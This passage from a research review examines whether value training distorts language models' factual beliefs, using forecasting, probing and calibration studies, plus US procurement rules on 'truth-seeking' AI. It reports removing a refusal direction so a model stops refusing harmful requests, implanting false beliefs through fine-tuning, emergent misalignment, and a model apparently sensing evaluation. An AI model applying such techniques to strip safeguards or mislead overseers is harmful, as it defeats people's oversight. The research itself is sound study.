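In a third experiment, GPT-4 rated descriptions of things such as teachers, dogs and hospitals. Its typicality ratings leaned toward the ideal in 39 of 46 cases. But one of the three questions used to measure typicality was whether the description was a "good example", which already invites a judgment of quality.

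None of this shows that training on approval caused the pattern, because Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't test a base model. Bear and colleagues found that the first numbers people think of also often fall between the average and the ideal, so GPT-4 could have learned it in pretraining from text that people wrote.

### Hedged forecasts

Forecasts of real events are a better test of belief, because the question is plainly factual and the outcome eventually settles it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that matched expert human forecasters on one benchmark. The paper reports that the system's language models hedge toward 50%. For an event with a true probability of about 85%, a model might forecast 60%. When the outcome was certain, models often gave 95%, on the grounds that something unexpected might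 happen.

This is the opposite of the overconfidence described in earlier sections, but the two are compatible. The earlier sections mostly measured a model's confidence in its own answers to questions that already had an answer. Forecasting models can also err in different directions, since the one that Sarfati and colleagues studied was overconfident about news events.

Alur and colleagues correct the hedging with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a factor, as a temperature does, and can also add a constant. A factor of 4.3 would turn 60% back into 85%, but it would also turn 95% into near certainty. The correction helps, so the forecasts must still have contained some information, as version A's did.

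They think the hedging probably comes from RLHF, which is plausible because a cautious forecast rarely looks badly wrong. Combining forecasts can create a similar error even without RLHF. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each finds a different, independent clue that raises the probability to 70%. Each is right to say 70%, and their average is also 70%, but the two clues together justify 84%. The Bridgewater system combines several forecasts before it applies the correction, so the size of the correction doesn't measure the effect of RLHF alone.

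Hedging is also not inevitable after post-training. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, survey attempts to train forecasters with the Brier score as the reward. One model with 14 billion parameters matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that too much of this training may have the opposite effect and push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. A proper score doesn't prevent this on a fixed set of questions, because a model that memorises which events happened gets a perfect score by giving those events 100% and the rest 0%.

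Hedging toward 50% is different from favouring good news or leaning toward yes. Suppose two countries have a 40% chance of signing a peace treaty, and a tester asks a model how likely they are to sign and how likely they are not to. An accurate model gives 40% and 60%. A model that leans toward yes might give 50% and 70%, which add up to more than 100%. A model that favours good news might give 50% and 50%, but so might one that hedges. To tell those two apart, the tester needs a good outcome that is also likely, such as recovery for a patient with an 80% chance of it. A model that favours good news would give more than 80%, while one that hedges would give less. The hedging that Alur and colleagues describe is therefore not evidence that their models favoured desirable outcomes.

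### "Truth-seeking" as a condition of purchase

US government purchasing rules now address the effect of value training on accuracy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), in July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

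The order argues that ideological training can "distort the quality and accuracy of the output", and that the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy for an agenda. It names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main danger and gives three examples. One image model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

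Only the example of the historical figures is about factual accuracy. The refusal example is a complaint about unequal treatment, and the apocalypse question is about what someone ought to do, so neither answer could be marked wrong on a factual test. Even the pictures don't show what the image model had learned about the past, because its training may have led it to treat a request for a historical scene as a request for a diverse one. A tester would have to ask it a plainly factual question to find out what it had learned.

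Supporters of the order can cite the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which is better evidence than these anecdotes that a social goal can reduce accuracy. But rewarding correct answers can do damage too, so the problem isn't specific to any ideology. Training a model to be neutral also trains it toward a value, and could cause the same kind of damage. For example, a model rewarded for balance might give 50% to a disputed claim that is 90% likely given the evidence.

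The rules that agencies apply mostly concern disclosure. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models. Vendors must give users a way to report violations and must supply basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and test results. Agencies may also ask about post-training that affects the factuality of outputs and about the results of bias tests. The requirements don't bind national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. The memo doesn't mention calibration, although a calibration test would directly check whether a model acknowledges uncertainty when it should.

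Agencies have since put this into practice in different ways:

- In May 2026, the Department of Energy, in an acquisition letter that implements the memo (2026), made compliance a condition of payment and told its buyers to require minimum accuracy levels and a plan for testing bias.
- The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, adopted a softer clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially worsens truthfulness.
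- The Pentagon issued contract templates on October 20, 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that its purchasing chief called compliance with the White House directives mandatory.

Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the General Services Administration's earlier draft, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts argued that the line between "ideological content" and a legitimate safety measure is subjective, and that the clause in the first draft gave no standard for drawing it. The government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias in its model, which some state laws increasingly require, as ideology. The firm also objected that the government could use undisclosed benchmarks.

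Critics also make a broader argument that neutrality is itself a value choice, because somebody has to decide which claims are ideological. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to, but part of the dispute about them is factual, such as whether employers respond differently to identical applications under different names. A model that omitted figures on this to appear neutral would fail the truth-seeking principle, but a tester might consider a model that included them ideological. Defenders of the order can reply that it restricts hidden judgments, not facts, and that vendors can comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions to the model. That is a good answer when everyone agrees on which claims are judgments and which are facts, but when they disagree, the result depends on the tester's own view.

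The usual test for neutrality can also favor inaccurate answers. Vought's memo and the Energy Department's letter both mention prompt pairs, in which a tester changes one detail, such as a political party or a social group, and compares the answers. Suppose grant applicants from one region succeed 30% of the time and those from another 20%. A model that gives 25% for both would look even-handed in this test, although both figures are wrong. If the tester asks how a funder ought to treat the two groups, identical answers may be right. To find out whether fairness training has changed a model's factual estimates, a tester therefore has to ask separately how often each group succeeds and how a funder ought to treat them, and check only the success rates against the records.

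## What do a model's internal representations show?

Measurements of models' internal representations suggest that ordinary post-training mostly preserves the base model's distinction between true and false statements, but some kinds of training move the representations of particular falsehoods toward those of true statements. It is unclear whether these measurements capture what a model believes, what it is about to agree with, or what people commonly say.

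### How researchers look inside

As a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on simple statements that are known to be true or false and records the activations at one token, usually the last. The simplest probe is a difference between two averages:

t = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

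Here t is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new statement, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching entry of t, adds up the products, and uses the logistic function to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (2, 5) for true statements and (−2, 5) for false ones. Then t, the difference between these averages, is (4, 0), so the second activation doesn't affect the score. A new statement with activations (0.5, 9) gets a total of 2 and a score of 0.88, so the probe classes it as true.

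The researcher can also add the direction t to the activations while the model runs. If this makes the model call false statements true, the direction affects its answers.

Researchers use activation patching to find where in the network a fact affects the answer. For example, they ask the model separately whether the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" and the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France" are true, and save the activations. They then run the model on the false statement again, replacing the activations at one token and one layer with those from the true statement. If this shifts the model toward "TRUE", the activations at that spot carry information that matters for the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where the fact has its effect.

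### What ordinary post-training preserves

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used both methods to compare base models with their post-trained versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. For Mistral 7B, all the correlations were 0.97 or higher except one, which was −0.08. In that case, the fine-tuned model was so bad at the task that it tended to call false statements true even without patching.

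These correlations make the maps look somewhat more alike than they are. Du and colleagues first set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest, so the correlations mainly show that the same few spots stand out. At individual spots, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Activations patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patches in the other direction often failed. Post-trained models can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but they have also developed new ones that the base model can't use.

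Post-training changed the truth direction little. A probe built on the base Llama model classified the post-trained model's activations about as well as a probe built on the post-trained model itself. On a set of general scientific facts, for example, the base model's probe was 80.9% accurate and the post-trained model's was 82.5% accurate. Adding the base model's truth direction to the post-trained model's activations also changed the post-trained model's answers about as much as adding its own truth direction did.

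Individual statements can switch between the true and false sides of a model's truth direction even if the direction stays stable. If warmth training taught a model that coughing can stop a heart attack, that statement would move from the false side to the true side, but a direction calculated from hundreds of statements about cities and chemical symbols would hardly change.

Refusal changed much more than truth did. Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. They then tried to stop the post-trained Llama model from refusing harmful requests by removing a refusal direction, and to make it refuse harmless ones by adding one:

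| Refusal direction used | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The post-trained model's own | 1% | 100% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the post-trained model. This fits the idea that value training mostly changes how a model acts, though the test didn't measure whether the model's estimates of harm had also changed.

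Du and colleagues also examined whether "entropy neurons" cause overconfidence. These neurons make a model more or less sure of its next token without changing which token is most likely. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so these neurons don't seem to explain the difference in confidence. However, the comparison didn't cover how strongly the neurons fire, so they could still behave differently in the two models.

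Preference tuning may affect normative concepts, such as justice, more than factual ones. *MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference tuning, and measured how much the tuning changed the way activations rotate from one layer to the next. The average change was 1.74 for normative concepts and 1.47 for factual ones. The difference is modest, and "war", which the paper classed as factual, changed the most. The measure also doesn't show whether any factual estimate became less accurate.

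### Testing how deeply a model holds a claim

To recognise a changed belief, researchers need to know what one looks like. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set out to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested how deep each belief went in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim when nobody mentions it? One task was to write code for a smart oven. Another was to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.
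- **Robustness.** Does the model keep the claim under pressure? Slocum and colleagues told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that made the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** Do truth probes and similar tools treat the claim like something the model learned in pretraining?

Researchers compared three ways of giving a model a false belief. A persuasive prompt made the model use the claim in related tasks, but the model often gave the claim up under pressure, and its activations still marked the claim as false. Editing the few weights associated with a fact did badly on nearly every test. Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbooks, often produced a belief that passed all three kinds of test.

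Training can therefore change what a model believes as well as what it reports, and these tests can often detect the change. The persuasive prompt also shows that a model can use a claim in related tasks without believing it.

The invented documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used it to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. The model didn't quite believe the law by the working definition, because its answers depended on how it was asked.

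### Historical characters and misaligned models

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used a truth probe and two belief-depth tests to study models that had learned to play a character. They chose 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Ada Lovelace and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each one, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One of the statements Darwin would have believed was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

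They trained Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

- **Persona fine-tuning** used 300 questions with answers in the character's voice.
- **Character training** started from a short description of the character's outlook. It used DPO to make the model prefer answers that fit the description, then fine-tuned it on the character's reflections about itself.
- **Misalignment training** used about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice. Training on narrow bad examples like these can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Here, 6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned.

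Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also presented each model with a false claim as if the model had already made it, then challenged the claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
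|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124, compared with other false claims | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Misalignment training | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning mostly changed what the model said. The model identified itself as the character in 98% of its answers, but its internal representations of the character's false beliefs hardly moved toward "true". When challenged, it often took a claim back while staying in character. It didn't give in to every challenge, though, and defended 64.9% of claims that were true both in the character's time and today.

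Character training also made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that the character wouldn't have accepted. But its probe result isn't directly comparable with the other two. The figure of 0.124 is how much further, at layer 30, the character's beliefs moved toward "true" than other false claims did. At layer 56, the difference was 0.201. This second figure is more reliable, because a probe built on plain text worked well on chat-formatted text at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layer 30.

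The misaligned model's shift of 0.28 is an average over the two kinds of false statement whose scores moved most. Scores for denials of historical atrocities moved by 0.29, and scores for praise of the people responsible moved by 0.27. Of the two, only the denials are clearly factual claims. Praise such as "Hitler was a visionary leader" is mainly a value judgment, so a higher score for it may not reflect a changed factual belief. Scores for simple factual errors, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany, moved by 0.01.

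The false medical advice might have taught the model to be careless about facts. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a smaller model on insecure code, which contains no claims about history. The model's internal score for denials of atrocities still moved 0.23 toward "true", compared with 0.41 in a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice. Training a model to behave badly can therefore shift its internal score for unrelated facts. This is some of the best evidence that training can change more than what a model says, but the experiments didn't test whether training for kindness or harmlessness has the same effect.

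Defending a claim is weaker evidence of belief than the probe shifts are. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including simple errors that the probe still scored as false. They defended ordinary true statements less often (35%), so they weren't defending everything indiscriminately, but belief can't explain all of the 56% defense rate. A warm model might do the opposite and, to be agreeable, give up a claim it believes.

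The two kinds of evidence partly agree. After persona fine-tuning, the models defended about 7% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those with a score one standard deviation above. But the correlation was only 0.21, so the probe score only weakly predicts whether a model will defend any one claim.

### One direction for "good" and "true"

A truth probe would be a poor guide to the effects of value training if it also responded to whether something is good. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found evidence of this overlap. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The direction along which its activations varied most had a correlation of 0.89 with whether it supported the statement.

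The same direction also tracked answers unrelated to policy. Lu and colleagues calculated one direction from judgments about whether words were positive or negative, and another from judgments about simple facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b". For the words, scores on the support direction and the positive-negative direction had a correlation of 0.96. For the facts, scores on the support direction and the true-false direction had a correlation of 0.995.

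Two directions can give highly correlated scores without being nearly the same. Suppose true statements have activations of (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). The direction (1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and −1, and the direction (0.5, 0.87) gives them scores of 0.5 and −0.5. These scores are perfectly correlated, although the directions are 60 degrees apart. Lu and colleagues also say that their directions are not identical.

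The steering experiments are stronger evidence. Pushing the model's activations along the support direction changed its answers to factual questions and led it to invent reasons for them. Pushed to say that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it claimed that "i" comes before "h". It could also support an answer by selecting true facts. When asked whether toads are frogs, it stressed their differences if pushed toward "no", but if pushed toward "yes", it pointed out that biologists class toads as frogs. Pushing harder made false but logically consistent explanations more common in all eight models, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

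The direction seems to track agreement rather than truth. In smaller models, it matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones. Lu and colleagues describe it as "assent" and expect it to have little influence on a question like "What is 3 + 8?", which gives the model nothing to agree or disagree with. They also measured it just before the model answered, when the activations are likely to contain the coming "yes" or "no". A direction that controls an answer therefore does not necessarily represent a belief, and the same caution applies to Du and colleagues' steering results.

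Sturgeon and colleagues measured their probe's output at the end of a statement, without asking the model to judge the statement. They built a separate probe that distinguished, with 95% accuracy, the false claims a character would accept from those it would reject. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so at least that model represented whether a character such as Darwin would agree with a claim separately from whether the claim was true.

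A shared direction for truth and value could make value training harder to separate from factual belief. A developer who trains a model to approve of encouraging statements might also make it more likely to agree that they are true. Lu and colleagues suspect that the direction forms in pretraining, when models learn how people write about truth and value. But they tested only post-trained models, and finding out whether post-training strengthens the direction would require comparing them with base models.

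### Moral judgments that affect grammar and prices

Moral value can distort a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with morality. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote sentences in which the morality of an action was unrelated to the number of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about using retirement savings to fund clean water.

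Cho and colleagues did the same with prices. They mentioned a cheap or expensive object, such as a $25 Casio watch or a $7,500 Omega, in a sentence about a good or bad deed, and asked models to rate the object's economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated more with the deed's morality (0.73) than with the object's real price (0.24). GPT-5.4 nano did better, with correlations of 0.46 for morality and 0.60 for price. Closed commercial models didn't show the effect on grammar, though some showed it on prices.

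These are factual errors, because an Omega doesn't lose value when its owner does something wrong. A single recalibration curve wouldn't fix them, since the size of the error depends on what the owner did as well as on the object.

Moral content changed the grammar and price ratings, but grammar and price hardly affected the moral ratings. When Cho and colleagues altered the models' activations along a "moral" direction, the grammar and price ratings became more accurate. Their method reversed the moral part of the activations instead of removing it, so it doesn't show exactly what the models would do without a moral signal. The result still suggests that the moral signal caused some of the error, and that the models had more accurate information about grammar and prices than their ratings showed.

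Models from the same family tended to show the confusion to a similar degree, which suggests that it comes from how developers train them. But pretraining could also be responsible, so we can't conclude that value training caused it.

### Truth, or what people commonly say?

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be responding to another property that usually goes with truth, such as being commonly said. "Paris is in France" is both true and commonly said, so a probe trained on such statements could learn either property.

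Du and colleagues found that probes work on topics they weren't trained on. They trained probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth, with accuracies between 77% and 97% for the base Llama model. This shows that the probes hadn't learned only about cities, but it doesn't answer the objection, because true statements are probably more common than false ones in all six sets.

The beliefs that Slocum and colleagues trained into a model can't settle the question either. Training on 40,000 documents that repeat a claim makes the claim common in the model's training text, so both explanations predict a higher probe score.

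The historical falsehoods are a better test because people once wrote about things like the aether as fact. A probe that tracks common statements should score such claims above falsehoods that nobody believed. In the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, falsehoods that the characters would have believed had a lower average raw score (−1.10) than those they would have rejected (−0.97). Claims that were true both then and now averaged 0.41. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, though modern writers may mention the old claims mainly to say that they are wrong.

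Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe might track how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. Testing it on a mix of common misconceptions and little-known truths would be useful, because the false statements in that set are more popular than the true ones.

### Refitting the probe after training

Training can rotate the truth direction, so a probe built on the original model may be inaccurate on the trained one. Researchers measure the rotation with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Llama 3.3 70B at layer 56, the average similarity between the old and new truth directions was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, 0.58 after misalignment training, and 0.40 after character training.

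Sturgeon and colleagues built a new probe on the trained model, but a new probe may not measure the same thing as the old one. It is fitted to whatever now separates the labelled true statements from the false ones, which could be their topic instead of their truth. An auditor who compares the two probes' scores therefore can't be sure whether the model's belief or the probe has changed.

The result still holds for the misaligned model despite this objection. The shift for denials of atrocities was 0.29 with the new probe, compared with 0.48 with the original.

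The result for character training is less certain. At layer 56, the character's false beliefs moved further toward "true" than other false claims by these amounts:

| Probe | Difference |
|---|---|
| New probe | 0.201 |
| Original probe | 0.04 |
| Original direction, with the scale reset on the trained model | 0.39 |

All three figures are positive, so the movement is probably real, but the largest is about ten times the smallest. When Sturgeon and colleagues removed the direction that distinguishes what the character would accept from what it would reject, 61% of the difference remained, so topic alone doesn't explain the result. The model's lower scores for modern truths are weaker evidence, because they appeared with the new probe but not the original.

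### The character's belief or the network's?

A network that can write as Darwin and as a modern biologist must contain information about what each believes. Some researchers argue that the helpful assistant is also a character, which post-training makes the network's default. If so, a false belief might belong to the character and not to the network as a whole.

Suppose, in the grant example, that warmth training produces an assistant that believes weak applicants have a 40% chance. If the same network still gives 20% when asked to write as a statistician, the network hasn't lost the original estimate. By the working definition, 40% would be the assistant's belief but not the whole network's.

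The experiments on historical characters don't fully separate role-play from false belief, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested the fine-tuned and character-trained models with a prompt that told them which character they were. A model that denies modern facts when told it is Darwin may only be playing the part well. Asking the same questions without the prompt, or with a prompt naming a different character, would show how far any false beliefs had spread.

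The misaligned models weren't trained to play historical figures, which makes a change in the network more plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the network already contains, while misalignment training partly changes how the network represents the world. But the misaligned model might have learned to play a villain who denies atrocities, and a probe built on that model's activations can't rule this out.

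The distinction between a character's belief and the network's arguably makes no difference to users. A patient who gets bad advice from the assistant is no safer just because the network could have given better advice while playing another character. The distinction does matter to the developer, because changing the prompt might correct a character's belief, while correcting the network's may take more training.

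### Translating activations into words

A probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language and could reveal something nobody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy learns to describe activations in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original.

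The tool has already been useful in safety testing. Its descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated in cases where it didn't say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods.

However, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being accurate, so a description could help with the reconstruction and still mislead a human reader. Studying a value-trained model adds another risk. The network that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of that model, so if the model is warm, the descriptions might be warm too.

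Anthropic has since put more emphasis on practical tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that its interpretability team now focuses less on fully explaining neural networks and more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translated activations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If such a tool produced "20% chance" from a warm model's activations while the model told an applicant 40%, an auditor would still need other evidence that the model used 20% in its decisions.

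## Which tests can separate a changed value from a damaged belief?

No single test can show whether value training changed a model's reports, its decision thresholds or its beliefs. But a series of tests can rule out most of the alternatives, provided the auditor has the model from before training and knows the outcomes of enough cases.

### Setting up the comparison

The auditor needs questions with known answers that the models can't have memorised, such as grant applications whose results came out after the training data ended. About half of the questions should involve the values that the training promoted, and the rest should be unrelated to them. The auditor asks the original model and the value-trained one every question in the same words.

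Auditors should choose how to read the probabilities before seeing any results. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested a preference-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Its ECE was 0.335 when they read token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and 0.074 when they counted repeated free-text answers to trivia questions. The two tests used different questions as well as different methods, but an auditor who chose between them afterwards could report whichever figure suited the conclusion.

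The number of questions matters too, because small samples inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model spreads 100 forecasts evenly over ten bins. Each bin has only ten outcomes, so the share of successes will differ from the average forecast by about 0.1 by chance. The measured ECE is therefore about 0.10 when it should be 0. With 1,000 forecasts it is about 0.03, and with 10,000 about 0.01.

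This inflation can hide a real loss of calibration because it is largest for a well-calibrated model. If value training created a true gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy in every bin, the ECE measured on 100 forecasts would rise only from about 0.10 to about 0.13.

### Recalibrating on held-out data

The auditor fits a correction to each model's probabilities on half of the cases and applies it to the other half. If the value-trained model's corrected Brier score is as good as the original's, its probabilities have kept their information, as version A's did. If the score is still worse, as version B's would be, they have lost information. If training changed only the threshold, the probabilities should match the original's before correction.

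A good corrected score doesn't show whether the bias was in the report or in the belief. A bad score can also be misleading, because a single correction may be too crude, as a third version of the grant model shows.

Suppose half of the 100 applications are for research on dangerous viruses, and the developer has trained version C to be harmless. The training lowered its forecasts for the virus applications but did not change its forecasts for the rest. In both halves, strong applications still succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 20%.

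| Applications (25 of each) | Version C's figure | Share that succeed | After one correction for all | After a correction for each topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus research, strong | 0.2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Virus research, weak | 0.05 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Other research, strong | 0.8 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Other research, weak | 0.2 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Brier score** | 0.256 | | 0.205 | 0.16 |

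The figure 0.2 now covers both strong virus applications and weak applications on other topics. Together they succeed half the time, so a single correction has to replace 0.2 with 0.5. Those 50 applications then have an average penalty of 0.25 and the other 50 have 0.16, which gives 0.205 overall, halfway between the original model's 0.16 and version B's 0.25. An auditor who stopped here would conclude that training had destroyed half of the model's useful information.

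Version C retains the information, since it still gives strong applications a higher figure than weak ones within each topic. Correcting each topic separately changes 0.2 to 0.8 for virus research and leaves it at 0.2 elsewhere, which restores the original score of 0.16. But only an auditor who knows which topics the training shaped can make those corrections. Splitting the applications by region, for example, would leave the score at 0.205 if each region had the same mix of topics.

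The shaped topics are much easier to find with the original model, because the auditor can compare the two models' forecasts question by question and see that only those for virus research have changed. Without the original, the auditor has to guess which features matter and test each guess on held-out cases. Testing one good guess doesn't take a huge sample, since with 100 held-out applications the improvement of 0.045 has a standard error of about 0.018. But an auditor who tries dozens of features will find some that seem to help by chance.

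Separate corrections can also add information the model never had. If the auditor fitted one correction to strong applications and another to weak ones, version B's figure of 0.5 would become 0.8 for the strong applications and 0.2 for the weak ones. Its score would improve to 0.16, but only because the auditor had sorted the applications. Splitting version C's figures by topic is safe because both topics have the same overall success rate. Where the rates differ, the auditor should apply the same split to the original model and compare the two corrected scores.

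Corrections also travel badly between kinds of question. Jin and colleagues tested four preference-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, with a temperature fitted either on other data or on similar questions:

| Model | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature from other data | ECE, temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
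| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Fitting the temperature on other data made calibration worse in two of the four models. Fitting it on similar questions removed nearly all of Llama's miscalibration, but an auditor who had tried only the first correction might have concluded that the miscalibration couldn't be corrected.

### Asking for the probability apart from the recommendation

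A model's recommendation depends on its estimate of the applicant's chances and on how high those chances must be before it recommends applying. An encouraging letter may also misstate the estimate. The auditor can separate these three factors by asking about the same weak applicant in three fresh conversations, each with a different request: a letter to the applicant, advice on whether to apply, and a forecast for the funder's budget.

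If training changed only what the model reports, the letter should change but the budget should not. If it changed only the model's threshold, only the advice should change. If it changed the model's belief, both the letter and the budget should change.

In this test, a distorted report can look like a changed belief. Training that rewards high numbers in letters may teach the model to give high numbers everywhere, including in budgets. It helps to ask a less direct question, such as how many of 50 weak applications the funder should expect to pay for. The model is less likely to have learned to inflate its answer to that kind of question, and if it still believes each application has a 20% chance, it should answer about 10. The question has to ask for the expected number, because a careful planner might sensibly set aside money for more.

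### Changing the stakes

Varying the penalty for wrong answers should reveal how sure a model must be before it answers, but only if the model responds to the penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the trial. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and at 100 only if it is at least 99% sure.

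The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 51% but still answered most questions when penalties were 10 or more. Its average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, was −0.69. A simple rule that used its stated confidence to decide when to answer would have scored almost exactly 0. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

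Wang and colleagues point out that a model's real confidence might be higher than the figure it states. That would explain these results only if the models were almost certain of nearly every answer, so they more likely ignored the penalties. If a value-trained model also ignores the penalties, its unchanged behaviour is no evidence that its threshold or its belief has stayed the same. The auditor should first check that the original model responds to the stakes at all.

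Models respond better when the prompt states the threshold itself. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told four models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and abstain if it fell below a given level. The models used their confidence to follow the rule. They didn't have to work out a threshold from a penalty, which may be where Wang and colleagues' models failed. Stating the threshold is also useful in an audit, because a model that follows it isn't using its own. If the value-trained model then abstains on different questions from the original model, a changed threshold can't be the reason.

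Kumaran and colleagues also estimated the threshold that models use when nobody gives them one. They first asked 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the model's confidence in each answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and fitted a curve to the results:

log-odds of abstaining = a − b × confidence

The implied threshold is a/b, the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. If a is 5 and b is 10, the threshold is 0.5. The full formula also adjusts for the difficulty of the question.

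Kumaran and colleagues didn't compare models before and after value training, but an auditor could. Fitting the curve twice, once to the confidence as the auditor reads it and once after recalibration, distinguishes the three explanations in simple cases. Suppose the original model is calibrated and has a threshold of 0.5:

| What training changed | Threshold from raw confidence | Threshold from recalibrated confidence |
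|---|---|---|
| The report: a belief of 0.5 now reads as 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The threshold: it rises to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The belief: the model gives 0.5 to answers that are right 60% of the time | 0.5 | 0.6 |

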